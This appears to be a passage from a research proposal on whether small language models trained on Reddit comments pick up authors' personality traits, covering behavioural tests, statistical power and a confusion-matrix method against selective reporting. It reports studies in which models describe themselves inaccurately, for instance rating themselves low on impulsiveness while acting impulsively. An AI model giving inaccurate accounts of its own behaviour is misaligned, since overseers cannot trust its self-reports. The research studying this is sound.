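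The Big Five predict specific actions only weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore also asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, such as a card game. In three of the four tasks, these answers predicted behavior about as well as people's stated intentions do, with an average correlation of .40. The best correlations for Big Five answers were about .06 or .07. But the models could see their earlier answers while doing the task and may have just stayed consistent with them. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link disappeared for most models, most sharply in the task that tested whether models give in to users.

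Models' self-reports may not match their behavior even when the questionnaire is written for language models rather than borrowed from human psychology. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers had an average correlation of only .09 with people's ratings of their behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares self-descriptions with choices in realistic scenarios. All 25 of its models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most acted impulsively more than half the time.

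These results mainly concern whether existing models' answers predict their behavior. Copies of one model trained differently might still give different answers, which would be worth knowing. But if only the answers changed, the training would have altered how the model describes itself, not necessarily how it behaves.

Tests of behavior should therefore decide the outcome. Several existing ones are far removed from Reddit comments:

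- how often the model says "I don't know" to a question it can answer
- how many of 32 cards it turns over in a game where most cards win points and a few lose them
- whether it changes its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagrees
- how confident it is in a factual answer, and whether its confidence drops when it reviews the answer

Researchers would write down in advance whether neuroticism should raise or lower each result. They might predict, for example, that the neurotic copies turn over fewer cards.

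If a language model judges the answers, the writing style of the models being tested could mislead it, as in the profanity experiment. Wu and colleagues avoided this by generating no text for their questionnaire. They compared the length-adjusted probabilities that a model assigned to several fixed answers and took the most probable answer. This removes the need for a judge, but a model trained on comments full of "I" will assign a higher probability to any answer containing "I". The answers should therefore be single words or letters, or match each other in function words and punctuation.

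PolyPythias models have had no chatbot training and may not understand the tests. Han and colleagues found that such base models give less stable questionnaire answers than their chat versions. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in their training text so that their models would know the format. Researchers could do the same here. They could also give every copy the same short chatbot training and test it before and after. The models may still be too small to play a card game, so the experiment would need simple choices or a larger model.

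### How many models to train

If neuroticism follows a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom thirds differ by about 2.2 standard deviations. Multiplying that number by a stylistic feature's correlation with neuroticism gives the expected difference in the feature. The highest correlation for any single word category in the large meta-analysis was .14, which gives a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. With 536 authors per group, chance would typically produce a difference of only 0.06, so the two groups' training texts would differ in style by more than chance would explain.

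It is much harder to predict how far the models' dispositions would shift. Suppose a model estimates each author's neuroticism from function words as well as possible. Function words explain about 1.3% of the variation in neuroticism between people, so the model's average estimates for the two groups would differ by only 1.3% of the 2.2 standard deviations between them, or 0.03. Using content as well would raise this to about 0.1. But a reader who realized that all the comments came from one group could combine the weak evidence from hundreds of authors to work out which group it was, and might then conclude that the two groups are 2.2 standard deviations apart. Nobody knows which of these cases training resembles.

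The number of models needed depends on how the shift compares with the chance variation between training runs. Let d be the shift divided by the standard deviation between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 1

runs, where 1.96 corresponds to the threshold and 0.84 to the 80%.

| Shift, in standard deviations between runs | Runs per group |
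|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 5 |

Pairing could reduce these numbers. A neurotic copy and a calm copy of the same PolyPythias version start from the same weights, so some of the chance variation should affect both equally and cancel out. PolyPythias has ten versions, and ten pairs are enough to detect a shift of one standard deviation if the two copies' scores have a correlation of .5 across versions.

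Researchers should first train several shuffled pairs to measure the variation between runs. If a shift of 0.03 on the human scale is far smaller than this variation, the experiment can detect an effect only if training has exaggerated it.

### Reporting every result

An experiment with five traits, several tests and many saved versions of each model has many chances to produce a positive result by luck. An informal 2026 study of subliminal learning in PolyPythias used a method that makes selective reporting harder.

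Its author chose three traits, a tendency to write about business, politics or entertainment, and first checked that each could be made to show in the models' output. The author then trained a student for each trait, tested every student for all three, and put the nine results in a table known as a confusion matrix. Each result is modeled as

score = overall average + student effect + test effect + γ (only if the student's trait matches the test) + noise.

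The student effect accounts for training data that raise every score, and the test effect accounts for scores that rise after any training. The remaining term, γ, is the extra rise when the trained and tested traits match. In a complete table, γ equals the average of the matching cells minus the average of the others.

The same method would work for authors. In this invented example, each number is a model's score after training on authors high in a trait, minus its score after training on authors low in it.

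| Authors chosen for | Neuroticism test | Openness test | Extraversion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Openness | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Extraversion | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The neuroticism score rises by 6 points when researchers choose the authors for neuroticism (the first cell), but it also rises by 5 and 4 points when they choose the authors for other traits. The first cell alone would therefore overstate the effect of choosing authors for neuroticism. The matching cells average 4.3 and the others 2.7, so γ is only about 1.7.

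In the PolyPythias study, γ was positive for the models' output (p = .0005) and for their activations (p = .02). The smaller p-value is misleading because its calculation treats many answers from the same three students as independent evidence. An experiment on authors should count each trained model as one observation, however many questions it answers.

The same author repeated the test for the entertainment trait with five different seeds. Only two of the five versions seemed able to pass the trait on or pick it up. The overall effect was strongest early in training and faded later. Someone who tried one or two seeds, or chose when to stop after seeing the results, could have reported either a strong effect or none. Researchers should therefore publish a plan that sets the number of runs and the stopping point before they start.

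### What the results would mean

The main comparison is between the neurotic and calm models for each version of the text. In this table, "yes" means they behave more differently than shuffled pairs do.

| Original | Paraphrased | Content replaced | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Content changes the model |
| Yes | No | Yes | Style changes the model |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Both do, or paraphrasing left some of the style |
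| Yes | No | No | Style and content work only together, or the editing damaged the signal |
| No | No | No | Any effect is too small for the experiment to detect |

The result in the last row wouldn't rule out an effect, because with 17 runs per group the margin of error would be about ±0.7 between-run standard deviations. The models might still write differently, for example by using "I" more, which would show that they had learned the authors' style without their dispositions. If a probe could also tell neurotic from calm authors in new comments on other topics, the models would be representing those dispositions without adopting them.

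If a model seems to pick up a disposition from its authors' style, it may have learned their real disposition or only a stereotype of people who write that way. To find out which, researchers could train a model on comments by calm people who often say "I". With a correlation of .10 between "I" and neuroticism, about 160 of PANDORA's 1,608 users would be in the top third for "I" and the bottom third for neuroticism. If training on their comments made the model more anxious, it would have learned the stereotype that people who often say "I" are anxious.
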